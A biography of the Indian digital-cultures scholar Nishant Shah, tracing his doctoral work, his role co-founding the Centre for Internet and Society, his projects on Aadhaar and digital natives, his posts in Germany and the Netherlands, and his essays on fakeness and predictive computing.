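# Nishant Shah: a professional biography, from Bangalore to Hong Kong

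## Where did Shah train, and what was his doctoral work about?

Nishant Shah is an Indian scholar of digital cultures who studies how people live, identify themselves and organise through digital technology. He co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore in the late 2000s, became a professor at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, in 2014, and joined the executive board of ArtEZ University of the Arts in the Netherlands in 2016. He is now an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and some of his writing there is about AI. These dates come from the university's staff page, *SHAH, Nishant*.

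His first degree, according to the same page, was a BA in English and computer science at St. Xavier's College in Ahmedabad, part of Gujarat University. He then went to Pune University for women's studies and for English literature, with a specialisation in postcolonial theory. For Pune, the Chinese University of Hong Kong lists two master's degrees, while Shah's own *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2013 lists one, in English, and a postgraduate diploma in women's studies. The older, more modest version is probably safer. He also took a postgraduate diploma in cultural studies at the Centre for the Study of Culture and Society (CSCS) in Bangalore, where he then wrote his doctorate. Neither document gives years for any of this.

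### A private institute in Bangalore

Cultural studies is the study of how everyday practices, media and institutions produce meaning and power. The field developed around a research centre at the University of Birmingham in the 1960s, and Indian scholars who took it up in the 1990s had to decide how much of that British history they needed. CSCS, a privately funded institute independent of any university, was one of the places where they worked this out. Its research covered cinema, gender, law, religion and cities.

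The institute's founding year is uncertain because the records of one funder, the India Foundation for the Arts (IFA), disagree. One IFA grant page, *Centre for the Study of Culture and Society*, gives 1998, while a later page of the same name gives 1996. The later page adds that the founding scholars thought the existing humanities and social sciences were no longer adequate to the problems of their time. IFA supported the institute's teaching from 2001, with a grant that paid for undergraduate courses in cultural studies at Bangalore colleges, including Christ College, where Shah later taught.

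The doctoral programme was small, with around 30 students in 2006, according to a report on larseklund.in by visitors who met the institute's former director, Tejaswini Niranjana, that year. *CSCS Ph.D. Programme in Cultural Studies*, a call for applicants that Bawa (2007) forwarded to a mailing list, required a master's degree in any subject. Students spent a year in residence, taking two semesters of courses heavy in reading and writing, and then moved to supervised research. The institute offered one year of funding. Each student registered with either Manipal University or Kuvempu University, which is why Shah's degree carries Manipal's name although he did the work at CSCS. The call postdates Shah's admission, so details may have differed in his year.

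### When he finished

The national thesis repository lists Shah's doctoral thesis, *The Technosocial subject: cities, cyborgs and cyberspace* (2013), as a 283-page work supervised by S. V. Srinivas and completed in spring 2013, about five years after the Centre for Internet and Society was founded. However, in a filmed interview with Malhotra and Krishnan, in *Freedom of Expression*, Shah said that he completed his doctoral work and then co-founded the Centre. A 2007 author's note lends his account some support, describing him as a final-year student who also worked as an information architect and consultant.

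Both can be true if he had done most of the research by 2008 and the writing-up, submission or examination was delayed. This is a guess, but such delays are common. If the repository's date is right, he spent his first years as a research director without the degree, and his doctorate overlapped with his work building the institution.

### The technosocial subject

Shah placed the thesis within "cyberculture", the body of writing on how computers and networks change everyday life. In the abstract, he called that writing flawed because it looked for universal answers to events that need detailed local explanation. He re-examined the crises that accompanied the internet's arrival in India to show that the field's ideas about space, the body and technology did not fit them, even though the panics and hopes seemed to repeat those seen elsewhere. He proposed putting history back into the field,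 which he said would give a better account of what people materially do on the internet, of how regulation was changing, and of new relations between citizen and state.

Shah's doctoral work centres on the technosocial subject, a person formed where law, digital technology and everyday practice meet. The theorist Sandy Stone had already used the phrase in 1991 for a person at ease in a world where technology and organism merge. Shah added the state, and with it the second meaning of the word "subject". His technosocial subject uses technology and is also subject to it, as a person is subject to a king.

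He arrived at this idea because he was dissatisfied with the cyborg. The word joins "cybernetic" and "organism", and by the 2000s writers on technology used it in two ways. Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto", which made the figure famous in the humanities, describes a half-imaginary creature that lives on boundaries and unsettles them. Other writers counted anyone with a pacemaker or anyone using a cash machine as a cyborg. Shah told Malhotra and Krishnan that the first kind could never be realised, and that the second, though useful in everyday terms, left no room for how consciousness and technology shape each other. He wanted a term for something between the two that would also cover people with no internet connection. Critics often told him that only a tenth of Indians were online and asked why he studied them. He answered that ambition and desire tie people to technology well before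 they have access to it.

His example was Ahmedabad, where he took his first degree. Redevelopment of the Sabarmati riverbanks had displaced 80,000 families, by his count, with no protest. He said that in his fieldwork the families did not describe themselves as victims of violence. They gave up their places willingly, hoping to return as respectable citizens of an "IT city". People with no power to stay may well describe a forced move as a choice, a problem Shah did not address in the interview.

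Shah named no cases in the abstract, so it is unclear whether the thesis has a chapter on Ahmedabad. But his papers from those years match the subjects in its subtitle. Besides the riverfront, he wrote about India's first flash mob, a 2003 gathering that strangers arranged by internet and phone and that the authorities soon made illegal. He also wrote about the cyborg again, at greater length and with more sympathy than in the interview.

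In *Material cyborgs; asserted boundaries* (2008), Shah treated the cyborg as a translator. A user of Orkut, then a popular social network, translates a physical self into a profile. Friends add testimonials, so the profile soon has several authors. The translation then runs in reverse, as users start to dress, talk and feel in line with the profile, and other people hold the body responsible for what the profile does. For Shah, the cyborg exists in this two-way translation, not in either direction alone.

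Shah's argument rests most strongly on a case from Lucknow in January 2006. As he tells it, policemen joined a gay dating site, posed as gay men and invited five users to meet them in a public garden. Four came, and the police arrested them. At the time, India punished same-sex acts under Section 377 of its penal code, a colonial law aimed at acts, not identities. Shah observed that the men had done nothing in the garden and that the charges rested on what they had written online. Three were married with children, but the authorities gave that no weight against their profiles. The policemen had typed the same fantasies but committed no offence. Shah concluded that the state had treated the online self as more real than the physical one. He called such people "reluctant cyborgs" because the authorities had made them cyborgs against their will. This point is stronger than the literary one about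 translation. It also meets the aim set out in the thesis abstract, because the legal consequence comes from Indian law and policing, and a general theory of the cyborg would have missed it.

### "Subject to Technology"

*Subject to technology* (Shah, 2007), an article in the journal *Inter-Asia Cultural Studies*, is the fullest worked example of the doctoral argument. It begins with what the Indian state wanted from computers. Shah argued that the internet developed among hackers and liberal academics in the United States, whereas in India it arrived with economic liberalisation, alongside satellite television and Coca-Cola, and the government invested in it from the start.

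Shah traced the policy through three projects. A 1996 scheme in partnership with Microsoft promised a computer in every home. An "e-literacy" campaign that began in 1998 replaced the language of education with that of training, and in one district of Kerala it aimed to reach more than 600,000 families. The third project was the Right to Information Act of 2005, which gave citizens a right to see government records. Shah saw the Act as the culmination of the other two because it rewarded citizens who could navigate digital files. This somewhat overstates the law's dependence on digital skills, since people can also apply on paper.

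The theory comes from Michel Foucault, the French historian of power. Foucault argued that the king could put his subjects to death, while the modern state justifies itself by keeping its population alive, and counts, surveys and disciplines people to that end. Shah proposed a further power, the power to make people visible. He argued that transparency both reveals and hides, as a pane of glass lets people see what lies behind it but goes unnoticed itself. A state that opens its files to the e-literate can at the same time lose sight of everybody else, and can watch its citizens through systems they no longer notice.

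The good online citizen, then, is trained, productive and visible. Shah tested this picture on people whom the state treated as its opposite.

The pornography case began in late 2004, when two underage students of the Delhi Public School recorded themselves in a sexual act on a mobile phone. The clip spread across the country within a day. An engineering student offered it for sale on an auction site, and the police arrested him and the site's chief executive. The boy was held in juvenile custody and released with a warning, while the girl faced no legal action. Shah reports that a court directive in February 2005 then made possessing such a clip punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison.

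Shah noted that the blame had not stayed with the people in the recording or with the boy who first passed it on. From this he argued that the state cared less about the sexual content than about its circulation, which had bypassed every censor and licence. Anyone with a phone could now make, perform in and watch pornography, and was therefore a potential offender, so the state responded by preaching "responsible usage" to all of them. Shah wrote that the state placed the crime on the consumer, but the two men the police arrested were a seller and a host. The directive on possession supports his argument much better than the arrests do. A simpler reason for leniency towards the students is that they were minors.

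His main example for cyber-terrorism is from 2003, when the government ordered more than 400 internet providers to block one Yahoo! discussion group from the north-eastern state of Meghalaya, saying it carried anti-government material. The providers did not know how to block a single group, so they blocked all of Yahoo!'s services. When the ban ended after 48 hours, curious users found a group of about 25 people who had posted fewer than 20 messages, mostly complaints about local corruption and the treatment of minority tribes. Much the same happened to the blogging site Blogspot in July 2006, after bomb attacks on trains in Mumbai.

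Shah thought it too easy to blame this, as many Indians did, on officials who did not understand the internet. He turned to two cases in which people had gone to prison. A court had sentenced S.A.R. Gilani, who taught Arabic at Delhi University, to death over the attack on the Indian Parliament, on evidence that included a mistranslated phone call. The police had arrested Iftikhar Gilani, an unrelated journalist, over "classified" documents on his computer that any university library in Delhi could supply. In both cases, Shah argued, the authorities accepted possession of the device in place of proof of a deed. He made the point more sharply in the interview with Malhotra and Krishnan, where he said that the label of cyber-terrorism was reserved for ordinary users, and that nobody used it when gunmen who really did rely on satellite positioning and internet-connected phones attacked the Taj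 hotel in Mumbai.

He told Malhotra and Krishnan that the logic resembled original sin, because the Indian citizen is born "in conditions of technology", and so under suspicion, and has to keep proving that he or she is not a pornographer, pirate or terrorist. The state promotes the technology while criminalising its users, and the "cyborg citizen" in the article's last pages is the product of both.

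The article's account of the law needs to be read with care. Shah wrote that S.A.R. Gilani was still waiting for his appeals, but the Delhi High Court had acquitted him in 2003 and the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal in 2005. He described the two men in the school case as acquitted on one page and as the only people convicted on another. He also treated ministers, policemen, judges and internet providers as one State with one imagination, although by his own account the Yahoo! blackout happened because providers could not carry out a narrower order. Still, the pattern he identified, in which access itself becomes grounds for suspicion, does not depend on the disputed details, and the Lucknow arrests also fit it.

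### Taiwan and Shanghai

Shah first wrote the article during six months as a visiting scholar at a centre for the study of sexualities at National Central University in Taiwan. The Chinese University of Hong Kong dates the stay to 2005–06, but Shah's older CV gives September 2006 to February 2007. The CV's dates are more likely because they span exactly six months and the article deals with events of July 2006.

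A fellowship from the Asia Scholarship Foundation later took him to Shanghai University for seven months. The Hong Kong page dates it to 2010–11, the CV to 2009–10, and a biography, Connected Learning Alliance's *Nishant Shah*, to 2008–09. The earliest date fits best, because Shah was already drawing on the completed research in a blog post of September 2009. His research there continued the subject from Ahmedabad. Shah wrote that Shanghai had become "a city of surfaces", whose dazzling screens and towers hid questions about governance and citizenship.

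## What did he build at the Centre for Internet and Society?

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a non-profit organisation in Bangalore that researched the internet in India and campaigned on the laws and policies that govern it. Shah was its first research director. He was 27 when it opened in 2008.

### Seven founders

Accounts disagree about whose idea CIS was. Sen (2014) wrote in *Sunil Abraham*, a profile for the newspaper Mint, that the legal researcher Lawrence Liang brought the idea to Abraham, an engineer and free-software advocate, who started CIS with initial funding from the philanthropist Anurag Dikshit. Sen mentioned Shah only as a member of Abraham's core team. A few months earlier, Madhukar (2014) wrote in *Worldwide Webmaster* that Dikshit decided to invest $1 million in an internet research centre in India, and someone then suggested Abraham as the person to set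 it up. Abraham recalled four employees at the start, including Shah. Shah's biographies usually call him a co-founder, though the Connected Learning Alliance version calls him "the founder".

The legal papers settle part of this. The Sunil Abraham Project's *Memorandum of Association (MoA) of the Centre for Internet and Society* is a transcript of the founding document, which the Bangalore registrar accepted on 4 July 2008. The seven signatories were Abraham as president, Liang as secretary, Shah, the youngest, as treasurer, and Achal Prabhala, Atul Ramachandra, Subbiah Arunachalam and Vibodh Parthasarathi. The society's rules, as its members amended them in 2009, define each signatory as a "founder member" with a vote and membership for life. Abraham (2009) named the same seven in *Members*, a page on the CIS website.

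Shah is therefore one of seven co-founders, and calling him "the founder" is wrong. The papers cannot show who had the idea. Neither profile credits Shah with it, but both are about Abraham and rely heavily on him.

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) thanks a single donor in its *Annual Report* for 2008–09, Dikshit's charity, the Kusuma Trust. Rohini Nilekani, another Indian philanthropist, also gave money later. According to the *CIS Annual Report* for 2013–14, donors had given 13.13 crore rupees (131.3 million) by the fifth anniversary, when CIS held an exhibition to show the public how it had spent the money.

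Foreign foundations paid for many of the projects, and this became a weakness. Indian non-profits need a government certificate to receive money from abroad, and CIS lost its certificate in 2025, long after Shah had left the staff. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2025), in *India cut off from Wiki money*, reported that CIS then had to halt its long-running Wikipedia programme, and that nobody had made public why the government refused to renew the certificate. CIS stopped all its programmes on 1 May 2025, citing regulatory changes, according to The Sunil Abraham Project's *Centre for Internet and Society*.

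### Research and advocacy

CIS had two directors in its first year, Abraham for advocacy and Shah for research. Abraham's side worked on particular policies. Its staff commented on the government's draft rules for making official websites usable by disabled people. Arunachalam sat on a committee that led the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research to adopt open access for its 39 laboratories. When the government consulted on open standards for its computer systems, it accepted three of the four changes CIS suggested.

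Shah's side has no such tally. He awarded research fellowships, designed courses for colleges in Bangalore and Ahmedabad, and planned comic books on piracy and digital natives. The Sunil Abraham Project's *Concept Note for the Centre for Internet and Society* summarises a founding paper of July 2008 that gives the reasoning behind this work. The founding paper argued that existing social science on the internet either studied behaviour or borrowed European and American theories that did not fit Asian conditions. CIS would write histories of how people in Asia had received technology and study how technology changed relations between the state and its subjects. This is very close to Shah's thesis, so he probably drafted that part of the paper.

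Abraham told Sen that the first four staff had worked "like four individual fingers" before they learned to act together. The two sides did sometimes work together. For example, Shah's CV lists a 2010 study of open government data in India that he wrote with Abraham and two colleagues.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong dates his directorship from 2009 to 2014. He may have started earlier, since the annual report for the year to March 2009 already gives him the title. The same report places him in Shanghai at the time, which supports the earliest of the three dates for his fellowship there. The magazine Frontline still called him research director in March 2016, when he was teaching in Germany, but its other titles for him match those on his CV from about 2013, so it probably used an old biography. CIS's author page for him, written after he joined ArtEZ, calls him a co-founder and board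 member.

### Histories of the Internet(s) in India

Shah's main programme in the early years was "Histories of the Internet(s) in India", a series of monographs he edited. The plural in the title reflects his doctoral argument that the internet's history in India is more than a late copy of the American one. CIS hired researchers on ten-month contracts to produce monographs, journal papers, workshops and teaching material.

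The Centre for Internet and Society awarded six of these fellowships in its first year. Asha Achuthan studied technology, gender and the body. Three historians studied how digitisation was changing the archivist's job, and Shivam Vij documented government censorship. Namita Malhotra, a researcher at the Alternative Law Forum, asked what place the law on pornography gave to pleasure. Zainab Bawa argued that a corporate style of "transparency" in government could produce new injustices, a suspicion Shah had voiced in 2007. Ashish Rajadhyaksha, of CSCS, examined the "last mile", the belief that Indian policies fail only at the final stage of delivery to the citizen. Later projects covered gaming and queer histories of the internet, according to The Sunil Abraham Project's *Centre for Internet and Society*, a summary of the next annual report.

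Pratyush Shankar's monograph on cities is closest to Shah's own fieldwork. Shankar taught architecture in Ahmedabad, and his proposal, which Shah (2010) posted as *IT, The City and Public Space*, started from the idea that a city's buildings and public places reflect its dominant technology. One of his examples was the railway reservation hall, where people used to queue for hours. Many now bought tickets online, so fewer people were using one of India's more democratic public spaces. Shankar planned to collect stories from individuals and groups about how the internet had changed their social and economic life, and then to map how those changes affected the city.

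He and a team of architecture and urban design students studied mainly Bangalore and Gurgaon. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's summary, he concluded that the rebuilding of Indian cities was supposed to symbolise information technology but was "really real estate and economic opportunism more than anything else". That fits what Shah had seen on the Ahmedabad riverfront and in Shanghai. But Bangalore and Gurgaon had both a technology boom and a property boom, which makes their effects hard to separate, so a city with only one of them would have been a better test.

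### *Overload, Creep, Excess*

In 2010 Shah and Rajadhyaksha began a longer project with Nafis Hasan, a three-year study of Aadhaar, the scheme that gives Indian residents an identity number tied to their biometrics. CSCS, not CIS, ran the project, and the team did fieldwork in seven states. Shah, Rajadhyaksha and Hasan returned to the material a decade later in *Overload, Creep, Excess* (2022), a book of three long essays.

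Each author took one word of the title. Rajadhyaksha's "creep" is the way a scheme spreads beyond its stated purpose. The government had promoted Aadhaar as voluntary, but Asian Review of Books' *Overload, Creep, Excess* recounts how it became a requirement for scholarships, free school meals and much else. Hasan's "excess" is the work that digital government pushes onto citizens. His example is land records. When the database is wrong, the owners have to get it corrected and live in legal limbo until then, which he calls "slow violence".

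In his essay, Shah regards information overload as a permanent condition, not a temporary nuisance. People produce information about themselves all day, algorithms use it to classify them, and they then see mostly what fits that classification. He calls these people "yousers". He argues that the state and companies increasingly deal with a simulation of the citizen built from data, whereas twentieth-century politics depended on representing actual citizens. This is the hardest of the three arguments to test. Hasan can point to a faulty land record, but Shah's claim is about how people understand themselves, so testing it would require evidence of what they thought before.

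The authors acknowledge that they withheld judgment in 2010, when friends and colleagues warned them that Aadhaar had totalitarian designs behind it. They now think they underestimated the National Population Register, a compulsory list of residents. They had believed it conflicted somewhat with Aadhaar, but now see the two as halves of one plan.

Their introduction also returns to an argument from Shah's 2007 article, that the Indian authorities treat possession of a device as proof of an act. Police had jailed activists and academics based on files from their computers, and an American forensics firm later found that some of the disks contained malware that could have planted evidence. These cases support the argument better than the ones Shah had in 2007, because the origin of the files is in dispute.

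In the foreword, the lawyer Chinmayi Arun notes that Justice Chandrachud cited Shah in his dissent in the Supreme Court's 2018 Aadhaar case. He cited Shah on the scheme's confusion of identity (who a person is) with identification (how a system recognises them). This is the clearest case of Shah's research influencing a legal argument.

### Digital Natives with a Cause?

The second large programme began with a $23,000 "scouting mission" for Hivos, a Dutch development organisation. Hivos wanted to know whether "digital natives" could bring about social change in developing countries. The writer Marc Prensky had popularised the term in 2001, and people generally used it for anyone born after 1980 who had grown up with computers.

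For *Digital Natives with a Cause?* (2009), Shah and Abraham reviewed the existing literature and consulted 12 people. They found that one camp called young people ignorant, addicted, self-absorbed and prone to stealing music, while the other praised them as tolerant and inventive. Neither camp defined digital natives beyond listing their habits, and both mostly described well-off people in rich countries.

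Shah and Abraham argued mainly that adults who called young people apathetic were relying on a pre-digital idea of political activity, and so missed much of what the young were doing. They also disputed the image of a rootless global youth. Digital natives, they wrote, had become "fiercely local", using worldwide networks to publish and organise around causes close to home. For that reason they disliked the term "digital activism", since they thought the activism mattered more than the technology. They wanted funders to support existing political spaces before building new ones, and to simplify grants because school and college students could not be expected to cope with the usual paperwork.

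The evidence was thin for such an ambitious report. Almost everything they read was in English. They excluded research on mobile phones, yet one of their findings was that mobile technology had changed how young people engage with the places they live in. They urged readers to listen to the young but had mainly consulted scholars, practitioners and activists.

The next stage partly corrected this. In 2010 the Centre put a survey of young users online, describing it as one of its first steps to interact with digital natives around the world. Shah then ran workshops in Asia, Africa and Latin America in 2010 and 2011. According to the Connected Learning Alliance biography, the whole community consisted of 150 young people and others with a stake in the subject.

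The inquiry led to a four-volume collection, *Digital (Alter)Natives with a Cause?* (Shah and Jansen, 2011), which Shah edited with Fieke Jansen. Its contributors included academics and activists, among them Alaa Abd El Fattah, a well-known blogger of the Egyptian uprising that year. Commentators were then arguing over whether Facebook and Twitter had caused the revolution, and Deccan Herald's interview with Shah, *Digital technology restructuring human relations*, set the collection against that debate. The inquiry had a narrower subject, how young people use technology to change "their immediate environments". The "(Alter)Natives" of the title were alternatives to the digital native of the earlier literature, and people could qualify by what they did with technology, whatever their age or upbringing.

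### Whose change?

In *Whose Change is it, Anyway?* (2013), a 40-page paper for Hivos, Shah questioned the word "change". He observed that researchers, activists and policymakers constantly invoked change when they wrote about digital technology, but had no adequate way of saying what counted as change, who intended it or who carried it out. A celebratory account of an online campaign skips these questions because it assumes that something changed and that the change was good. The questions were also awkward for Hivos, which funded projects in the hope of change, and it deserves credit for publishing them.

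Denisse Albornoz took up the paper directly in *Methods for Social Change* (2013). She planned nine months of interviews with activists and collectives in Bangalore to find out what moved middle-class young people to take part in civic life. One of the gaps she wanted to fill was how such motives turn into lasting participation. CIS and Hivos also used the paper as the starting point for "Making Change", a set of profiles and interviews from South and South-East Asia. Both responses came from the programme that had produced the paper, so they show that colleagues found its questions useful but do not test it independently.

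### Consumers and citizens

In *Consumer ambitions must not override citizen rights* (Frontline, 2016), Shah applied the same question, who speaks for whom, to the dispute over Facebook's Free Basics, which offered Indians free access to a selection of websites. Opponents said it broke net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all online content alike. In February 2016 the telecoms regulator sided with them and barred operators from charging different prices for different content.

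Shah welcomed the order as "a good corrective". He said the state had invited the companies in after deciding that it could not build the networks alone, and he did not accept that they had greedily invaded a public resource. In his view, the state had failed to make them open about what they were doing. He wanted the same openness from the regulator, which he asked to name the experts behind one of its consultation papers and disclose their conflicts of interest. He added that CIS declared its own interests.

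He objected to Facebook on constitutional grounds. The company had presented itself as a caring state that would bring the poor online. But citizens with a grievance against a state can appeal to a constitution, which is public and open to negotiation, while Facebook's users have only its terms of service. People may want a free connection as consumers, but the offer must not override their rights as citizens.

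He was also uneasy with his own side. The protesters were mostly people who already had the internet, and nobody had much evidence of what those without it thought of Free Basics. He believed that India could not connect everyone through public infrastructure alone and would need companies like Facebook and Google, under strict checks. He gave little evidence for this, but it gained some support later that year, when Reliance Jio, a private operator, launched with very cheap data and many millions of Indians came online without Free Basics.

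## What posts did he hold in Germany and the Netherlands?

Shah began working with Leuphana University while he was still research director in Bangalore. His European posts spanned the next decade and often overlapped. The Chinese University of Hong Kong publishes the fullest list of them and is the only source for most of the dates.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–14 | Leuphana University | International tandem partner, digitisation incubator |
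| 2014–18 | Leuphana University | Professor of culture and aesthetics of digital media |
| 2014–17 | Leuphana University | Academic director, Leuphana Digital School |
| 2016–18 | Leuphana University | Senior research fellow, institute on computer simulation |
| 2016–20 | ArtEZ University of the Arts | Executive board member and dean of the Graduate School |
| 2020–22 | ArtEZ University of the Arts | Director of research and outreach; professor of aesthetics and cultures of technology |
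| 2020–23 | Radboud University | Professor by special appointment, Faculty of Arts |

From September 2016 until sometime in 2017, he was a professor, a research fellow and the head of an online school in Lüneburg, and he also helped govern an art school in the Netherlands. Some of these posts must have been part-time.

### Lüneburg

As a "tandem partner," Shah was an outside scholar who worked alongside Leuphana's own researchers. He worked on Hybrid Publishing, a project about academic publishing in print and digital form. According to Leuphana University, it ran from May 2012 to March 2016 with money from NBank, the development bank of Lower Saxony. The university lists him as one of 15 project staff under three leaders. The project suited his views on open access, which his Leuphana profile presents as a political commitment. The profile also says that all his research is free to download,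 although several of his chapters from those years appeared in commercial handbooks.

The professorship was probably temporary. In its 2016 interview with him, *Managing the Arts. Nishant Shah im Interview*, Leuphana University called him a *Verwaltungsprofessor*, an acting professor who fills a chair for a limited time. Akademie Schloss Solitude, an artists' residency in Stuttgart, and Webstock, a conference in New Zealand, call him a visiting professor in their biographies of him. He taught digital humanities, human-computer interaction and the use of digital technology in development, according to Digital Earth, a fellowship programme where he was a mentor.

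### Mentored courses

MOOC normally stands for "massive open online course", a free course that thousands of people can join but most do not finish. At the Leuphana Digital School, the M stood for "mentored". The school's largest project under Shah was "Managing the Arts", which it ran in 2015 and 2016 with the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute.

In *Get Mentored on Managing the Arts*, Shah, Seyfarth and Haydeyan explained the design before the first run. People could join as "Supporters", with a light workload, or as "Participants", who worked in teams of five on six assignments with help from tutors and mentors. Participants who finished could earn a university certificate worth five European credits. The teams studied four real arts organisations, in Bangkok, Berlin, Budapest and Lagos. Chris Dercon, then director of Tate Modern in London, moderated.

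Goethe-Institut's *MOOC Managing the Arts* (2017) reports 24,000 participants from 175 countries over the two years. It gives a completion rate of 40 per cent for those with mentors, against an average of 10 per cent for MOOCs. The comparison favours the course, because the mentored participants had signed up for a heavier workload and were probably more committed to begin with. Only 1,800 people had mentors. The university issued 450 certificates, equal to a quarter of the mentored group and fewer than 2 per cent of everyone who enrolled. The mentoring may well have worked, but few participants received it.

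Shah defended the teaching method in the 2016 interview. He said digital learning could not simply extend the classroom, because academic marking rests on an old idea of the teacher declaring answers right or wrong. In arts education, he argued, no answer exists in advance. The course therefore assessed whether people had learned and how they had reached their analysis, and much of the feedback came from other learners. He called the learners co-creators of knowledge and said those in the first run had invented ways of working together that nobody could have coded into a platform.

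The first course did not fully live up to this, because a jury judged the teams' answers, even if it also considered how they reached them. According to Goethe-Institut's *Managing the Arts*, 80 teams submitted a marketing plan for one of the four organisations, and the jury picked three winners. One team won a trip to Lagos to present its ideas.

While he directed the school, Shah also criticized courses like these. His essay "Putting the 'C' in MOOC" appeared in a collection edited by Elizabeth Losh in 2017, his last year in the job. The C normally stands for "course", but the essay's subtitle is "Crises, Critique, and Criticality in Higher Education". Losh placed it among the book's critiques, along with an open letter in which philosophers at San José State University objected to teaching with a Harvard professor's recorded lectures. In the interview, Shah complains about online courses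 that reproduce the lecture hall and its marking, which suggests how he reconciled the two roles. He did not discuss the other common complaint, that universities use such courses to spend less on teachers. A course with mentors partly answers that complaint, because people still have to be paid to teach it.

Leuphana and the Goethe-Institut followed the two courses with a joint master's programme. The German science news service idw announced it for October 2018. By then Shah's main job was in the Netherlands.

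### ArtEZ and Radboud

ArtEZ University of the Arts appointed Shah "Dean of Research" from 1 September 2016 and said he would keep his Leuphana professorship. He became one of three members of its executive board, with Marjolijn Brussaard, the president, and Wim Fiselier, dean of the undergraduate school. His task was to build up the new Graduate School, which combined ArtEZ's research and master's courses. The school had four professorships, each with its own research field, and wanted to add more.

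Biographies give this job several titles. Webstock calls him "Dean of Graduate School", Akademie Schloss Solitude calls him "Vice-President Research", and Digital Earth adds "Acting Director of Research Development". "Vice-president" is a loose but understandable title for a board member who served under a president. The Solitude biography is less reliable on other points, since it says he still directs research in Bangalore, a post he left in 2014.

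In 2020 he moved from the board to a research post with a professorship in "Aesthetics and Cultures of Technology". ArtEZ University of the Arts calls this post a *lector*, the Dutch title for someone who leads a research group at a university of applied sciences or the arts. The full academic title, *hoogleraar*, is used at research universities such as Radboud. English biographies use "professor" for both.

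At Radboud, in Nijmegen, his title was *bijzonder hoogleraar*, or professor by special appointment. Dutch universities create and pay for ordinary chairs, but an outside body, usually a foundation or an association, sets up a special chair with the university's consent and normally pays for it. The holder often works only a day or so a week. Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin, called him an "endowed professor" at ArtEZ and Radboud in 2022, and the Berlin festival transmediale also gave him a single title covering both institutions. ArtEZ may therefore have sponsored the Radboud chair, though neither biography names a sponsor. ArtEZ University of the Arts' *Professorship in Aesthetics and Cultures of Technology*, a profile from his time there, mentions only one role at Radboud, a seat on a research institute's advisory board.

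The same profile describes his field broadly, as "infrastructures, collectivity, and subjectivity in the digital turn", but his projects were more specific. ArtEZ University of the Arts' *Aesthetic Warfare* describes one that began in January 2021, on misinformation, "fakeness" and how people produce knowledge. He also co-edited collections for ArtEZ Press on feminist design, publishing in times of crisis and storytelling, and edited a podcast on online teaching during the pandemic. The professorship depended heavily on him, and ArtEZ discontinued it when he left.

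### *Really Fake*

The main book of these years is *Really Fake* (2021), by Alexandra Juhasz, Ganaele Langlois and Shah. Juhasz, a film-maker and media scholar in New York, planned it with Shah in Arnhem in November 2019. They agreed on twelve headings, and each then wrote an essay under them. Langlois, a communication scholar, added a short opening chapter in response to their draft. ArtEZ University of the Arts counts the book as a product of Shah's professorship, although the plan predates the professorship. Shah's publication list in Hong Kong does not name Langlois as an author.

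In his essay "Between Memory and Storage", Shah argued that the usual remedies for fake news, fact-checking and better-informed readers, miss a deeper change in who has the authority to verify a statement. He began with two people he described as partly fictional. A grandmother has four surviving photographs from her first 35 years and tells a different story about them each time she shows them. An eight-year-old boy has more than a thousand pictures on a website that his mother started before he was born. Shah called the grandmother a "subject of memory" and the boy a "subject in storage", whose record people will believe over his own memory if the two ever conflict.

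Shah plainly prefers the grandmother's position. Her contradictory stories cannot all be accurate, but he values the freedom to change what a picture means. His reasoning is a good defence of family stories but a weaker defence of claims that other people have to act on.

He then gave examples of institutions overruling people. In 2014 Sanrio, the company that owns Hello Kitty, announced that the character was a girl and not a cat. Millions of fans had believed she was a cat, but the company's version prevailed, and Shah warned that platforms hold the same power over their users' identities. He reported in an endnote that Sanrio soon conceded it was "going too far" to say she was not a cat, which weakens the example a little.

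The case of IsAnyoneUp is more important to Shah's argument. Hunter Moore's website published intimate pictures of people, mostly women, without their consent. In Shah's account, Moore was stopped because some of the pictures came from a hacked account, and the harm to the women counted for little. He concluded that the law had protected the data better than the body. Moore closed the site in 2012 and federal prosecutors charged him in 2014, though Shah wrote that a Californian court shut it down in 2013. The charges did concern hacking and identity theft, so the error does not damage his argument.

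Shah thought storage could also help people. In 2017 Raya Sarkar, a graduate student in California, published a list of Indian academics whom anonymous accusers had named as sexual harassers, and by November it had 72 names. Some older feminists objected that it bypassed due process. Shah argued that putting the accusations in a shared document gave old experiences a standing that personal testimony would not have had. This may explain why the list survived the backlash, but Shah had no answer to the problem that a document can give a false accusation the same standing.

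The essay ends with Blank Noise, an Indian project against street harassment. Its volunteers put tables and chairs in lanes that women avoided and invited the men there to sit and talk. Shah wrote that the lanes became some of the safest and that former harassers helped to change them, but he gave no figures. He offered the project as proof that people can use networks without adopting their speed. He concluded that the danger lies less in false information than in people's "distance from it", and that the cure is closeness to information and to one another.

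Langlois was blunter about the politics, writing that the shout of "FAKE!" is "never about truth, it's about domination", because it aims to destroy trust in whoever is speaking. She also explains why people keep sharing false stories after others have debunked them, which Shah leaves vague. On her reading, the stories justify a fear and anger that those people already feel.

### Fake futures

Shah extended the argument from the past to the future in *Formulating Fake Futures* (2023), an essay that reuses several headings from *Really Fake* and first came out in Danish as *Falske fremtider* (2022). He begins by observing that the future is always "fake", since nobody can verify it until it has happened. He argues that people used to accept this and treated the past as fixed and the future as open, but that predictive computing has reversed the two.

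His evidence is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019 the tax authorities wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. They used a risk model that learned from earlier data and gave people without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score. Officials asked parents who had already proved their entitlement to prove it again, but would not tell them what was missing. In Shah's view, the state used the model to decide in advance that the parents would be guilty, and then reopened a past it had already approved. *Really Fake* had described a similar reversal in the case of Bettina Wulff, wife of a former German president, whose name Google's search box linked to a false rumour about her past. The Dutch case is much stronger because the prediction led the state to demand money from parents.

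The theory around the case is weaker. Shah assigns probability to the past and possibility to the future, and he claims that computers introduced the use of probability to judge the future, though insurers and lenders had done this long before. The Dutch case was new because the model was secret and officials were ready to punish people on the basis of a risk score. Better law could address both problems without a new theory of time.

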